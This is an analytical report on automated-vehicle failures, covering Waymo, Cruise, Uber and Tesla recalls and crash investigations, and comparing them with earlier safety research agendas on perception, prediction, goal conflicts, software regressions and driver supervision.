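The collision with the pole happened only once. On May 21, 2024, a Waymo car with no passengers was pulling over at low speed in a Phoenix alley when it hit a wooden utility pole. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024), which covers 672 vehicles, Waymo listed four conditions that all had to hold for such a collision:

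- The pole stood within the boundaries of the road, and the map showed no hard edge between it and the drivable surface.
- The perception system had given the pole a low "damage score".
- The pole was in the car's intended path.
- Nothing else stood near the pole that the car would have avoided anyway.

Waymo did not define the damage score in the filing, but the score presumably estimates how much harm hitting an object would cause. A car needs some such estimate to avoid braking for every drifting leaf. If the score works this way, the sensors had detected the pole, but the software had rated it as acceptable to hit.

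The list of conditions also shows a weakness in one of the remedies from 2018, the proposal by Cheng and colleagues to score test plans by the pairs of values they cover. If each condition is either true or false, there are 2⁴ = 16 combinations. Five well-chosen tests can cover every pair of values, so a plan could get a perfect score with eleven combinations untested. The combination in the Phoenix alley could easily have been one of the eleven. Waymo changed both the software and the map, so that a car would hit a similar pole only if both corrections failed.

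The flood case began on April 20, 2026, when an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph limit. The software detected water that might be too deep to cross, but the car slowed down and drove in. Waymo described the defect in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), stating that on faster roads the car "may slow but not stop" when it detects such water. The recall covers 3,791 vehicles.

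On the day of the incident, Waymo introduced an interim remedy that used weather controls and map changes to keep cars away from fast roads when and where flooding was more likely. This shrank the operational design domain without changing the driving behavior. The final remedy was still in development on May 11, according to NHTSA's *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026). The interim remedy does not seem to have been enough. Later that month, Waymo suspended all service in Atlanta, San Antonio, Houston and Dallas, which SFist (2026) attributed to extreme weather and to cars driving into flooded areas.

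### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo had far more trouble with roadworks. In Phoenix, one of its cars on April 11, 2026 and five more on April 19 failed to recognize ramp closure signs and drove past them into planned freeway construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its cars responded to closures. Then, on May 18, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking a lane closure and entered freeway lanes under construction. Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo said the Bay Area cars entered the lanes because the software had put too much weight on avoiding other freeway hazards, had failed to recognize the construction zone, or both.

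The heavy-tail arithmetic treats each surprise as a separate event, but a closure stays in place for hours and every car that passes runs the same software, so several cars can make the same mistake. Five did so on one day and seven on another. The power cut in San Francisco in December 2025 similarly stalled many Waymo cars at once.

The recall covered 3,871 vehicles, all those able to drive on freeways without a human driver. The new software was meant to recognize construction zones better, give them higher priority relative to other hazards and slow the car whenever it might be in one. Waymo also changed its operations to identify planned closures in advance and let remote staff do more to help a car that had entered one. The Phoenix works had been scheduled, so a car with access to the schedule would not have had to rely on detecting the closure from its signs. Waymo began to resume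 freeway driving on June 25, and by June 29 every driverless car had the new software.

Waymo cars drove into closed freeway lanes eight times between October 1 and November 6, according to the later recall documents cited by Rivers (2026) in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. The eight presumably include the three cars that entered a closure on US 101 on November 5, a date given in Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). On November 6 Waymo changed its software to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes", according to the filing quoted by Wilkins (2026) in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*. Three days later, three more cars drove into lanes that cones marked as closed.

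In a separate incident on November 6, which involved no cones, California Highway Patrol officers were running a traffic break on Interstate 280, using their own vehicles to hold back the traffic behind them. A Waymo car tried to pass them. It moved briefly onto the shoulder, according to Rivers. The footage described by Potter in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* shows an officer swerving in front of the car to make it slow down.

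California's Department of Motor Vehicles, which licenses driverless cars in the state, barred Waymo from its freeways from November 11. The department called the company's driverless freeway operations an "imminent hazard to public safety" and said Waymo's cars had repeatedly entered zones where workers and equipment were present. A spokesman told KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* that the incidents followed earlier restrictions and corrective actions. The order became public on November 17, and Waymo stopped freeway rides in its other markets too. Potter reports that Waymo must show that its cars reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other roadway hazards to get the ban lifted.

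Waymo filed two more recalls on November 19. The closed-lane recall had no final remedy, so the company kept its cars off freeways in the meantime. The other concerned intersections where a police officer or other emergency worker directs traffic by hand. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that it followed a collision in which a car had obeyed an officer's directions until something temporarily blocked its view of the officer. Waymo had finished installing that fix on November 6. Press reports on the closed lanes give two different counts of recalled cars. The figure of 3,871 comes from the June filing, while Rivers gives 4,488 for the November recalls, which appear to cover the entire driverless fleet.

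Waymo replied that nobody had reported a collision or an injury from the closed-lane events, and pointed to its overall record, in which it counts 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers have. This means California acted on near misses. But the absence of collisions is weak evidence that such entries are safe. Even if the eleven entries in October and November were independent, that result would be compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with a collision chance as high as 24% per entry, since 0.76¹¹ ≈ 0.05. Some of the cars entered together, so the entries were not independent and the evidence is weaker still. Waymo's overall record is an average over all driving, which is a poor guide to the risk to people working on foot behind a row of cones.

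### Sun, fog and dust

Waymo's cases involve things on the road, while NHTSA's investigation of Tesla concerns poor visibility. The agency opened it in October 2024 after four crashes in which Tesla's driver assistance was in use and sun glare, fog or airborne dust had reduced visibility. One crash killed a pedestrian. In March 2026 NHTSA upgraded the investigation to an engineering analysis covering about 3.2 million vehicles. The agency's central concern was whether the software detects when visibility is too poor for its cameras and warns the driver in time to react.

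The investigation does not establish a defect, but if the concern is right, this is a clear example of distributional shift. A pedestrian is an ordinary object, but one in glare looks different from most of the pedestrians in a network's training images. It would also be an example of the silent failure that worried Amodei and colleagues, because a car that doesn't detect that its view is obscured won't respond by slowing down or handing control to the driver. Tesla's system relies on cameras, so it has no lidar or radar readings to check against a washed-out image.

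### Recognition and response

A car can fail to recognize what is in front of it, or recognize it and respond wrongly. The agendas dealt mostly with failures of recognition. The table sorts the Waymo cases by what the company reported.

| Case | Events | What went wrong | Failure of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chains and gates, 2022–2024 | 16 | How the software detected the barrier, or how it responded | Unclear |
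| Utility pole, May 2024 | 1 | Low damage score, and no hard edge on the map | Judging the harm |
| Flooded road, April 2026 | 1 | Detected the water, slowed, did not stop | Response |
| Phoenix ramps, April 2026 | 6 | Did not recognize closure signs | Recognition |
| Bay Area lanes, May 2026 | 7 | Wrong priority, failure to recognize the zone, or both | Unclear |
| Closed lanes, October–November 2026 | 11 | Improper recognition and failure to avoid the lanes | Unclear |
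| Officer directing traffic, 2026 | 1 | Followed directions, then lost sight of the officer | Keeping track |

In 34 of these 43 events, the public account does not distinguish a failure to recognize the hazard from a failure to respond to it correctly. Waymo presumably knows from its logs, but outsiders mostly can't tell, which limits how firmly anyone can say that the agendas focused on the right problem. The Phoenix ramps fit the agendas' warning well, but the flood does not. Neither does the 2025 school bus recall, because the cars had stopped or were stopping for the bus before they moved off too early, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025).

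The flood is the hardest case to fit to the agendas, because the car succeeded at the part they considered difficult. Koopman wanted cars to detect surprises and stay safe, and the National Academies later wanted a car that meets something novel to slow down and leave more room. Waymo's software detected the water, and the car slowed. Once a car has detected a danger, the safe response is less obvious on a road with a 40 mph limit than most of the early papers assumed. Stopping in a traffic lane can get a car hit from behind, and most water on a road is shallow enough to drive through, so the planner has to weigh the two dangers with poor information about both. Waymo confined the defect to "higher speed roadways", which suggests that the danger of stopping contributed to it. The Bay Area entries may have a similar explanation, if the cars went between the cones to avoid another hazard.

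### Whether the surprises were rare

Very little on this list is unusual. Gates, floods and roadworks are among the first hazards a driving instructor might mention. Most of the failures also came in groups. At first sight, this is evidence against the idea of a heavy tail of situations so rare that a fleet may never meet the same one twice.

There are two reasons for caution. The first is that a company is more likely to file a recall when a failure repeats, so recalls are a poor record of one-off surprises. A single event can prompt a recall, as happened with the pole and the flood, but nobody outside the companies knows how many strange single events ended with a hard brake and no report. The second is that "roadworks" may be one kind of surprise or thousands, depending on how well a fix for one site works at others. Waymo changed its response to closures after Phoenix, and within a month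 seven cars had gone between cones near San Francisco. It changed the software again in June, and by October cars were again entering closed lanes. This is roughly what we'd expect if each layout of cones, signs and trucks were partly a new problem.

We would also expect this if the June fix was not very good, or if the fleet was driving many more freeway miles by the autumn. Without knowing how many closures Waymo's cars passed correctly, nobody outside the company can say which explanation is right. The first entry in the November count came more than three months after the return to freeways, so the fix may well have helped for a time.

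### How well the agendas foresaw these cases

Recognition failures get a foresight grade of 2, the same as the Florida crash. Varshney's warning about scarce examples applies here too, and Burton and colleagues applied it to car cameras in 2017. The warning was central to both papers, which appeared years before Waymo's first chain collision. Neither paper described a chain, a ramp sign or a coned-off freeway lane, so a 3 would be too high. Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki also get a 2 on incomplete categories, because their reasoning about pedestrians applies to closed lanes with almost no change.

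Koopman's heavy-tail paper also scores 2 because it explains how a company could keep fixing failures and still meet new ones. The events of October and November 2026 are consistent with this explanation but don't prove it. Amodei and colleagues' warning about silent failure gets a provisional 2 for Tesla's low-visibility crashes. That score would drop if NHTSA found that the software had detected the glare and warned drivers in good time.

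The grade is 1 for cases where the car registered the danger and responded badly. Amodei and colleagues warned about badly chosen objectives, but their cleaning robot breaks a vase because its objective leaves vases out. Waymo's software took account of both the water and the need to keep moving, but weighted them wrongly. ISO/PAS 21448 covers such a case only in the sense that it covers any limit in what the software can do. An engineer who read all of these papers in 2019 would have looked for floods that the car could not detect, but would have had little reason to test how it responded to a flood it had detected.

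## Wrong predictions, competing driving goals and software updates

The Waymo car that drove into flood water in April 2026 had already detected the water. Other automated cars have made similar mistakes with a pedestrian, a city bus, a pickup truck and many school buses. The sensors detected the object in time, but the software then either mispredicted what the object would do or gave one driving goal too much weight.

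Prediction depends heavily on how the system labels objects. A typical system first decides what kind of object it has detected, then combines how such objects usually behave with how this one has moved so far. A car in a traffic lane will probably follow the lane, while a person on the curb might wait or step out. If the label is wrong, or the object is unusual for its class, the prediction can be wrong even if the sensors measured every distance and speed correctly.

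The planner then has to balance conflicting goals. The car should avoid hitting anything, obey the law, make progress, keep out of the way of ambulances and buses, and not brake so hard that the driver behind runs into it. In some scenes no path is best for every goal, so engineers weight or rank the goals. A ranking that works in thousands of scenes can still produce absurd behavior in another.

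### What the agendas said about parts, goals and changes

McAllister and colleagues gave the closest warning about prediction in 2017. They described an intersection where perception misses an oncoming car's turn signal and the later stages treat the incomplete picture as fact. On goals, Amodei and colleagues had warned in 2016 of negative side effects, the harm a system does to things its objective leaves out.

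Burton, Gauerhof and Heinzemann warned in their 2017 safety case that new hardware or a software update can make a tested network worse. Engineers should therefore check the whole car again after a change, including the parts they did not touch. Robotaxi companies have to do this often. Version numbers in one of the recall reports discussed below show that two software releases were only four weeks apart.

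### The Tempe crash, second by second

The crash that killed Elaine Herzberg in March 2018 is the best documented case of a wrong prediction. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs what Uber's software registered as she walked her bicycle across a lit, dry road outside a crosswalk. The test car was approaching at about 44 mph.

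| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (from radar) | None; not in the car's way |
| 5.2 | Unknown object (from lidar, as are all later labels) | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane to the left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and unknown object | Switches between the two paths above |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
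| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane to the left |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path |

Uber's system tracked the woman the whole time, but until the last 1.2 seconds it did not predict that she would enter the car's lane. Uber had designed the software to discard an object's past positions whenever its label changed, so it treated her as a newly detected object each time it relabelled her. The software assumed that an unknown object had no goal and was stationary, and that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would travel along that lane. She was crossing steadily from left to right, which fitted neither assumption, and the software kept discarding the earlier positions that showed this movement.

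A correct label might not have been enough either. Uber's software did not consider crossing the road a possible goal for a pedestrian away from a crosswalk. It could predict that path from the pedestrian's speed, but only if it kept labeling her a pedestrian. Yet NTSB noted that the fleet had driven this route about 50,000 times and that Uber trained its human operators to expect jaywalkers, using motorized dummies on a closed course.

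The changing labels were a perception problem of the kind the machine learning papers described. But the rules about discarding history and about crosswalks were design decisions that a reviewer could have found, much like the sign error in a conventional program. The fault is easier to locate here than in most failures of learned software.

Uber's emergency braking design made things worse. Uber defined an emergency as a situation that required braking harder than 7 m/s² (about 0.7 g) or braking that built up faster than 5 m/s³. Because Uber feared that false alarms would cause violent maneuvers, the software delayed braking for one second while it checked that the hazard was real or the operator took over. It did not alert the operator during that second. The car then braked up to its limits only if doing so would prevent the collision altogether. Otherwise, it sounded an alarm and began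 to slow gently, as it did in Tempe. The operator, who had been looking at a phone, turned the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

How much did the late prediction matter, compared with the withheld braking? The recorded speeds allow a rough answer, because the distance a car needs to stop is its speed squared divided by twice its deceleration:

2.5 seconds before impact: 19.9² ÷ (2 × 7) ≈ 28 m needed, about 47 m available

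1.2 seconds before impact: 19.3² ÷ (2 × 7) ≈ 27 m needed, about 22 m available

The car could have stopped in time by braking 2.5 seconds before impact. Uber's limit on how fast braking could build up would have lengthened the stopping distance to about 42 m, which still left some room. At 1.2 seconds, the car could no longer stop. Full braking would have cut the impact speed to about 17 mph, which pedestrians often survive, but with the build-up limit it would have been roughly 35 mph, not much better than what happened. The one-second delay therefore did less harm on its own than it first appears. The car needed an earlier forecast or a braking system that could act faster.

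The Volvo that Uber had converted came with automatic emergency braking. Uber switched it off whenever its own software was driving, because the two sets of radar used the same frequencies and the brake controller had no way to rank commands from both systems. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's walk with its system switched on. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. These results probably overstate the system's performance, because Volvo assumed perfect sensors and was testing its own product. However, a British research center found on a closed course that the same model either avoided a dummy pushing a bicycle or slowed sharply before hitting it.

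After the crash, Uber changed its software to keep an object's history when its label changed, treat crossing away from a crosswalk as a possible goal, brake without the one-second delay, and let braking increase faster, at up to 20 m/s³. In Uber's simulation, the new software began braking more than four seconds before the point of impact. Uber reported no increase in false alarms, but by then it was testing at 25 mph or less, where a false alarm does less damage and may well be rarer.

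The worry about false alarms was reasonable in itself. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-067*, the agency opened an investigation in December 2022 after three reports that robotaxis operated by Cruise, a company backed by General Motors, had braked hard and been hit from behind. Making a planner brake less readily makes the vehicle less likely to be hit from behind but more likely to hit something in front, so engineers have to decide how many false alarms and missed hazards to accept.

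### A left turn, a long bus and a towed pickup

Cruise had faced that choice in San Francisco earlier the same year. On June 3, 2022, one of its driverless cars was turning left as another car approached from the opposite direction at about 40 mph, in a lane reserved for buses and right turns with a 25 mph limit. Cruise's software predicted that the other car would turn right, into the street the robotaxi was entering, so a safety feature called the reflexive planner braked hard to avoid a head-on collision. The robotaxi stopped in the intersection, and the other car went straight and hit it near the right rear wheel. Gizmodo reported two injuries.

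Cruise described this as a choice between "two different risk scenarios" and said the software had picked the one less likely to cause a serious crash, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22E-072* (2022), which covers 80 vehicles. The police put most of the blame on the other driver. Cruise nevertheless stopped making unprotected left turns and shrank its service area until it had installed new software on July 6. According to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2022), a fuller version of the same document, the idea of filing a recall came from NHTSA.

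Cruise stressed that this was one crash in more than 123,560 driverless left turns of this kind. Even at that low rate, a fleet making a million such turns a month would have about eight of these crashes every month. Drivers routinely break traffic rules, so software that predicts their paths from lane markings needs a fallback prediction. Cruise said its new software would have chosen a path that avoided the collision, which suggests that the crash was not simply bad luck.

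In March 2023 a Cruise car ran into the back of an articulated city bus, which had front and rear sections joined by a flexible middle. As the bus pulled out from a stop ahead of the car, the software detected both sections. The rear section then swung across and blocked the car's view of the front one, and the bus began to slow. The software kept treating the hidden front section as moving forward and predicted that the rear would follow it, although the rear was visibly slowing. The car braked too late to avoid the collision.

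Uber's software had discarded an object's history too quickly. Cruise's software relied on old observations for too long, and gave more weight to a forecast about something the car could no longer see than to a measurement of something it could. A general rule to keep an object's history would have helped in Tempe but not with the bus. How much to trust old evidence depends on the situation, so these errors are hard to remove with one rule.

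In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-029* (2023), Cruise traced the fault to a release of January 12, 2023, about ten weeks before the crash, and said it installed a correction in all 300 affected vehicles within two days. The bus crash was therefore also a regression, meaning that a new version did something worse than the old one. It is less clear whether the left-turn crash was a regression. The recall for that crash covers only a release dated May 13, 2022, but Cruise did not say how earlier versions would have behaved.

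Waymo's December 2023 case was not a regression, since the recall covers software going back to March 2022. A tow truck in Phoenix was pulling a pickup backwards and at an angle because the pickup's wheels were turned. The tow truck was in the center turn lane, and part of the pickup stuck out into the next lane. A Waymo car coming up from behind mispredicted the pickup's motion and hit it. The tow truck kept driving, and a few minutes later a second Waymo car hit the same pickup.

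Both contacts were at low relative speed, and neither caused an injury. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024), which covers 444 vehicles, Waymo called such an arrangement of vehicles exceptionally rare, and it very likely is. But cars running the same software repeated the same mistake, as they did at the freeway closures, so a rare situation can cause more crashes than its rarity suggests.

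### How a courtesy became a recall

Waymo recalled 3,067 vehicles over a school bus failure that involved all three problems. The software made a wrong prediction and put one driving goal ahead of a more important one, and a software update combined the two errors.

Waymo's software included features to keep its cars from holding up priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. On August 20, 2025, the company released a version that changed how the software predicted what other road users intended to do, and most of the fleet had it by mid-September. With the new predictions, a car that had stopped for a school bus would sometimes calculate that it was in the way of the bus or another priority vehicle. It would then drive on to clear the path while the bus's red lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out. According to Waymo's report to NHTSA, the priority-vehicle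 features had been in the software for some time before the update without causing this behavior.

A small calculation shows how a change in one component can reverse the output of another that nobody edited. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a stopped car moves off when

(chance that it is blocking the bus) × (cost of blocking) > (cost of passing the bus)

and the two costs are 3 and 2. If the old software puts the chance of blocking at 10 percent, the left side is 0.3 and the car stays put. If the new software puts it at 80 percent, the left side is 2.4 and the car goes. Waymo has not published how its planner weighs these things, and it may use ranked rules instead of sums. Either way, the engineers who changed the prediction software had no obvious reason to look at the code for school buses.

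In the 2004 taxonomy's terms, the feature contained a dormant fault. Its ranking of goals had been wrong from the start but did no visible harm until another part of the software began sending the feature different numbers. This explains why Waymo corrected the ranking in the new software, so that moving out of the way no longer takes priority over standing still for a school bus. A mistaken prediction that the car is blocking the bus should therefore no longer matter. In the formula, this is like setting the penalty for passing so high that no probability can outweigh it.

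The first known event was on September 22, when a car slowed to 5 mph for a bus and then kept going. The incident that prompted NHTSA's investigation happened in Atlanta the same day, but the descriptions differ enough that these may be separate events. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) describes a Waymo car with nobody at the wheel that came out of a side street on the bus's right and stopped. It then steered around the front of the bus and down its left side, passing close to children who were getting off. A car stopped at the front corner of a bus could plausibly be in the bus's way, which fits Waymo's explanation. NHTSA opened its investigation on October 17 based on a single media report of the Atlanta incident, reasoning that a fleet driving about two million miles a week had probably done the same thing elsewhere.

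Waymo's engineers found the cause in October while investigating a rise in the number of cars passing stopped buses. On October 30 the company decided to send a correction ahead of its normal release schedule, and it updated every affected car between November 5 and November 17. It knew of 12 traffic citations linked to the behavior, dated September 25 to November 14, and no collisions.

Driving more test miles before the release would have been a weak way for Waymo to catch this problem. At two million miles a week, the fleet covered roughly 18 million miles between mid-September and November 17, and received about one citation for every 1.5 million miles. The police probably see only a fraction of such events. Even if the true rate was five times higher, a 100,000-mile test drive would have had about a 70% chance of encountering none. Simulating stopped school buses would have been far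 more efficient, provided that some scenes placed the car where it seemed to block the bus.

### Whether the remedy worked

The school district in Austin, Texas, kept its own count of incidents and listed 19 in a letter. On November 24, 2025, Topka, the head of NHTSA's defects office, emailed Waymo about the letter (*School Bus Follow Up Austin*, 2025). Topka asked whether Waymo had stopped driving at pick-up and drop-off times, as the district wanted, whether it had developed a software fix, and whether it would file a recall. Every Waymo car had already had the new software for a week. Waymo's safety board decided on a recall on December 2.

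Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that five of the Austin incidents happened in November, after Waymo said it had updated its software. Some of those may have involved cars that didn't have the update yet, because Waymo was still installing it until November 17. Waymo said at the time that it believed its cars now did better than human drivers around school buses.

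In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), NHTSA then demanded a description of every relevant design change since March 2020 and of the part remote staff had played in the incidents. The recall query that followed in November 2026 covers 2,895 vehicles, nearly three quarters of the company's fleet according to *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (St-Pierre, 2026). Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports six incidents from schools in Atlanta in addition to the 19 from Austin. In one of the Austin cases, a car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing the street.

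Most of the incidents that NHTSA identified came after the remedy, but the remedy may still have made them much less frequent. The fault was present for about nine weeks, and nearly a year has passed since. If there were ten incidents in the first period and eleven in the second, most would have come after the remedy, but the weekly rate would have dropped by about 80 percent. The actual numbers would settle this, but Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) reports that the total is hidden in the public version of the agency's filing.

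A lower rate would not fully answer NHTSA's concern, because a recall remedy is supposed to remove a defect and Waymo had told the agency that its update "addresses this issue".

Waymo says it has had no school bus citations since March 2026, St-Pierre reports. If the record is accurate, it counts in the company's favor, because the period includes the last months of one school year and the start of another while the fleet was growing. But a car can pass a stopped bus without getting a citation, and the first event in Waymo's own chronology did not lead to one. The record is also consistent with the November 2025 correction having left much of the problem unfixed until later changes over the winter.

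According to Waymo's filing, its engineers were investigating "increased rates" of passing stopped buses, which implies that the cars had sometimes passed them before the August release. If those earlier passes had a different cause, correcting the regression would only have restored the old rate. A later release could also have introduced a new fault.

### Is this a side effect in the 2016 sense?

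At first glance, the school bus case looks like a clear example of what Amodei and colleagues described. Engineers gave the car the goal of keeping out of the way of priority vehicles, and in following it the car drove past a line of children. Taken alone, the feature has the flaw they warned about, because it doesn't account for why the bus had stopped.

But the planner did have a goal of stopping for school buses, and the cars did stop or begin to stop. As with the flood, the designers had included both considerations but ranked them badly, this time for a situation in which one of them rested on a false prediction. An engineer looking for missing goals would not have found this conflict between stated goals.

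The feature was meant to prevent a side effect. A car that always stops at the slightest doubt will block buses and ambulances, a harm to others that a simple objective such as "reach the destination safely" leaves out. Waymo wrote a rule to prevent that harm, and the rule sent its cars past the stop arm. Amodei and colleagues discussed penalizing a system for changing its surroundings more than necessary. Such a penalty might have kept the car still, but only if the engineers treated standing still as the neutral choice. If they measured impact by how much the car delays other traffic, the same penalty would have favored moving.

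The 2016 idea describes part of this failure, because it explains why a goal that looks harmless can do damage when a machine pursues it literally. But it does not explain why the damage began in September 2025, after the same goal had apparently caused no trouble for years. The warning about updates is much more useful for explaining the timing.

### How well the agendas foresaw these failures

The highest grade for prediction errors is a 3, which goes to McAllister and colleagues for the mechanism in the Tempe crash. Their intersection scene was published before the crash and was central to the paper. A stricter reader would give it a 2, because a test built from that scene would have included an oncoming car but no pedestrian. Cruise's left turn gets a 2. The software apparently relied on a single prediction of where an oncoming car would go, but it had identified the lane correctly, whereas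 the error in the 2017 scene starts with a missed cue. The articulated bus and the towed pickup each get a 1. The agendas named wrong predictions as a category but didn't explain how a car could detect an object and still mispredict the object's movement.

Goal conflicts also get a 1, for the same reason as the flood. McAllister and colleagues' remarks on traffic law do not raise the grade, because they don't cover what should happen when the law conflicts with another goal.

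Regressions after updates score a 2 because Burton, Gauerhof and Heinzemann described the mechanism plainly in 2017, six years before Cruise's bus crash, and addressed it in one of the five main claims of their safety case. They had in mind a retrained network that gets worse at its own task, whereas in Waymo's case a change to prediction disrupted a separate feature, but their claim about changes elsewhere in the car covers that too. An engineer who took the paper seriously would have rerun the school bus tests after changing the prediction software, but could not have learned from it to include a bus that the car seemed to be blocking.

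## Drivers who are asked to supervise the automation

When a robotaxi's software mispredicts the path of a bus, nobody in the car can correct it. Makers of driver assistance rely mainly on the driver to catch such mistakes. By the time the agendas appeared, psychologists had been explaining for more than thirty years why people do this job badly.

### Why watching is harder than driving

Designers automate what they know how to automate and leave the rest to people. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, a paper about industrial plants, called what remains "an arbitrary collection of tasks". The operator has to monitor the automation and take over when it fails. Even motivated people cannot stay alert for much more than half an hour when very little happens on what they are watching. To take over, the operator must diagnose what has gone wrong and use manual skills, which fade without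 practice. Operators usually have to take over when conditions are abnormal, so they do the hardest part of the work while out of practice. Strauch, in *Ironies of Automation: Still Unresolved After All These Years*, credits Bainbridge with anticipating problems that later led to accidents.

The problem is worse in cars because a driver may have only a second or two to respond, as Casner, Hutchins and Norman pointed out in 2016. Drivers also learn what a system can do mostly by using it. After several hundred uneventful approaches to stopped traffic, a driver has good evidence that the car usually brakes, but almost none about the rare cases when it won't.

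A better system can therefore be more dangerous, at least for a while. The rate of uncaught errors is

(errors per mile that need the driver) × (share of them that the driver misses)

Here are three versions of a system, with invented numbers:

| Errors that need the driver | Share the driver misses | Uncaught errors per million miles |
|---|---|---|
| 1 per 1,000 miles | 0.1% | 1 |
| 1 per 10,000 miles | 5% | 5 |
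| 1 per 1,000,000 miles | 50% | 0.5 |

The second version makes a tenth as many errors as the first, but its driver has relaxed and misses five times as many. The third makes so few errors that the driver's inattention hardly matters. Whether real products pass through a stage like the second depends on how fast attention falls as errors become rarer, and outsiders don't have good figures for either attention or error rates.

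Koopman and Wagner (2016) discussed the loss of the driver as a backup under the heading of the driver being "out of the loop". ISO 26262 lets engineers take account of a driver's ability to control the car after a malfunction. They cannot count on that ability in a driverless car, and it is doubtful that they can when the driver is in the seat but has stopped watching.

### Williston, Mountain View and Tempe

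The first well-known test of these warnings was a crash near Williston, Florida, in May 2016. The car was using Tesla's Autopilot, which combines automatic steering with cruise control that keeps a distance from the car ahead. According to the NTSB's 2017 report, Autopilot was on for 37 minutes of the 41-minute trip, and the car detected the driver's hands on the wheel for 25 seconds of that time. The NTSB attributed the crash to a truck driver's failure to yield and to the Tesla driver's inattention, which it said was due to overreliance on the automation. It also listed Tesla's design as a contributing factor because it let the driver disengage from driving for so long.

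In March 2018, a Tesla on Autopilot in Mountain View, California, steered out of its lane into the paved triangle between a freeway and an exit ramp. It hit the barrier at about 71 mph, killing the driver. The NTSB found that the driver had probably been distracted by a game on a phone, and the car had detected no hands on the wheel for the last six seconds. Autopilot's own steering created the hazard in this crash, whereas in Florida it had failed to respond to one. The driver needed to notice a change in the car's steering after a long period in which it had steered well.

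Neither driver had been trained to supervise automation, but the operator of Uber's test car in Tempe had, and was paid to watch the road. NTSB found that the operator had been looking at a phone on and off throughout the trip, and named this as the probable cause of the crash. Uber had reduced the crew from two people to one a few months earlier. A camera in the car recorded the operator, but managers rarely checked the recordings. NTSB listed Uber's failure to guard against complacency as a contributing factor. The operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. This is only one case, but it suggests that inattention isn't limited to careless customers.

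### What drivers did in the last seconds

The best evidence covering many crashes comes from NHTSA's engineering analysis EA22-002, which grew out of an investigation of Teslas that hit parked emergency vehicles. Fortune (2022) reported the early findings. In crashes with video, drivers should have been able to see the emergency vehicles an average of eight seconds before impact. Many drivers had their hands on the wheel, as Tesla required, and still did nothing. On average, Autopilot gave up control less than a second before the crash, too late for the handover to help.

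By the time it closed the file in April 2024, the agency had reviewed 956 crashes reported up to August 2023. According to NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024), it set aside 489 of them, for example because the data were too thin or because another vehicle was at fault. The other 467 fell into three groups:

| Type of crash | Crashes |
|---|---|
| The car's front hit something in its path that an attentive driver had time to respond to | 211 |
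| The car slid off a wet or otherwise slippery road | 145 |
| The driver turned off automatic steering by accident, and the car left the road | 111 |

For 109 of the frontal crashes in NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024), investigators could use recordings to measure how long the hazard would have been visible to an attentive driver. It was visible for at least five seconds in 59 crashes, and for more than ten seconds in 19 of those 59. At 70 mph, a car covers about 156 meters in five seconds. A driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes hard needs roughly 117 meters, so five seconds is usually enough time to stop.

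Few drivers used the time to brake or steer. Among 135 incidents with usable data on the driver's response, 82% of drivers braked less than a second before impact or not at all, and 78% steered that late or not at all. One of the fatal crashes happened in Warrenton, Virginia, in July 2023 and closely resembled the one near Williston. A Tesla at highway speed hit the side of a tractor-trailer that was turning across its path, seven years after the first such crash made international news.

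The accidental overrides have a different cause. If a driver pulled on the wheel hard enough, automatic steering switched off, but cruise control stayed on. The car kept its speed and felt much as before, while nobody was steering. Of the 55 such crashes that NHTSA studied in detail, 43 happened less than five seconds after the override. The agency also tested competing systems, which paused when the driver steered and then resumed on their own. On a Tesla, the wheel resisted the driver's correction and then automatic steering turned off, a design that can discourage drivers from taking part in the driving at all.

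Every driver in the sample crashed, so these figures leave out drivers who looked up in time. People driving without automation also brake late before many collisions, and the agency published no comparison group for that. We therefore can't tell from the analysis whether Autopilot made driving more dangerous overall. Tesla's own statistics don't settle this either, because its cars mostly send data on crashes in which an airbag or similar device fires, and airbags deploy in only about 18% of crashes reported to police. The agency's comparison of designs is stronger. Tesla was an outlier among carmakers in combining a system that would operate almost anywhere with weak checks on whether the driver was paying attention.

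### A recall aimed at attention

On December 12, 2023, after discussions with the agency, Tesla recalled all 2,031,220 cars in the United States with Autopilot. Tesla conceded in its filing that the system's controls "may be insufficient to prevent driver misuse". It issued a software update with more prominent warnings and stricter checks on the driver. By January 2026, 2,007,492 of the cars, or nearly 99%, had received the update, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026).

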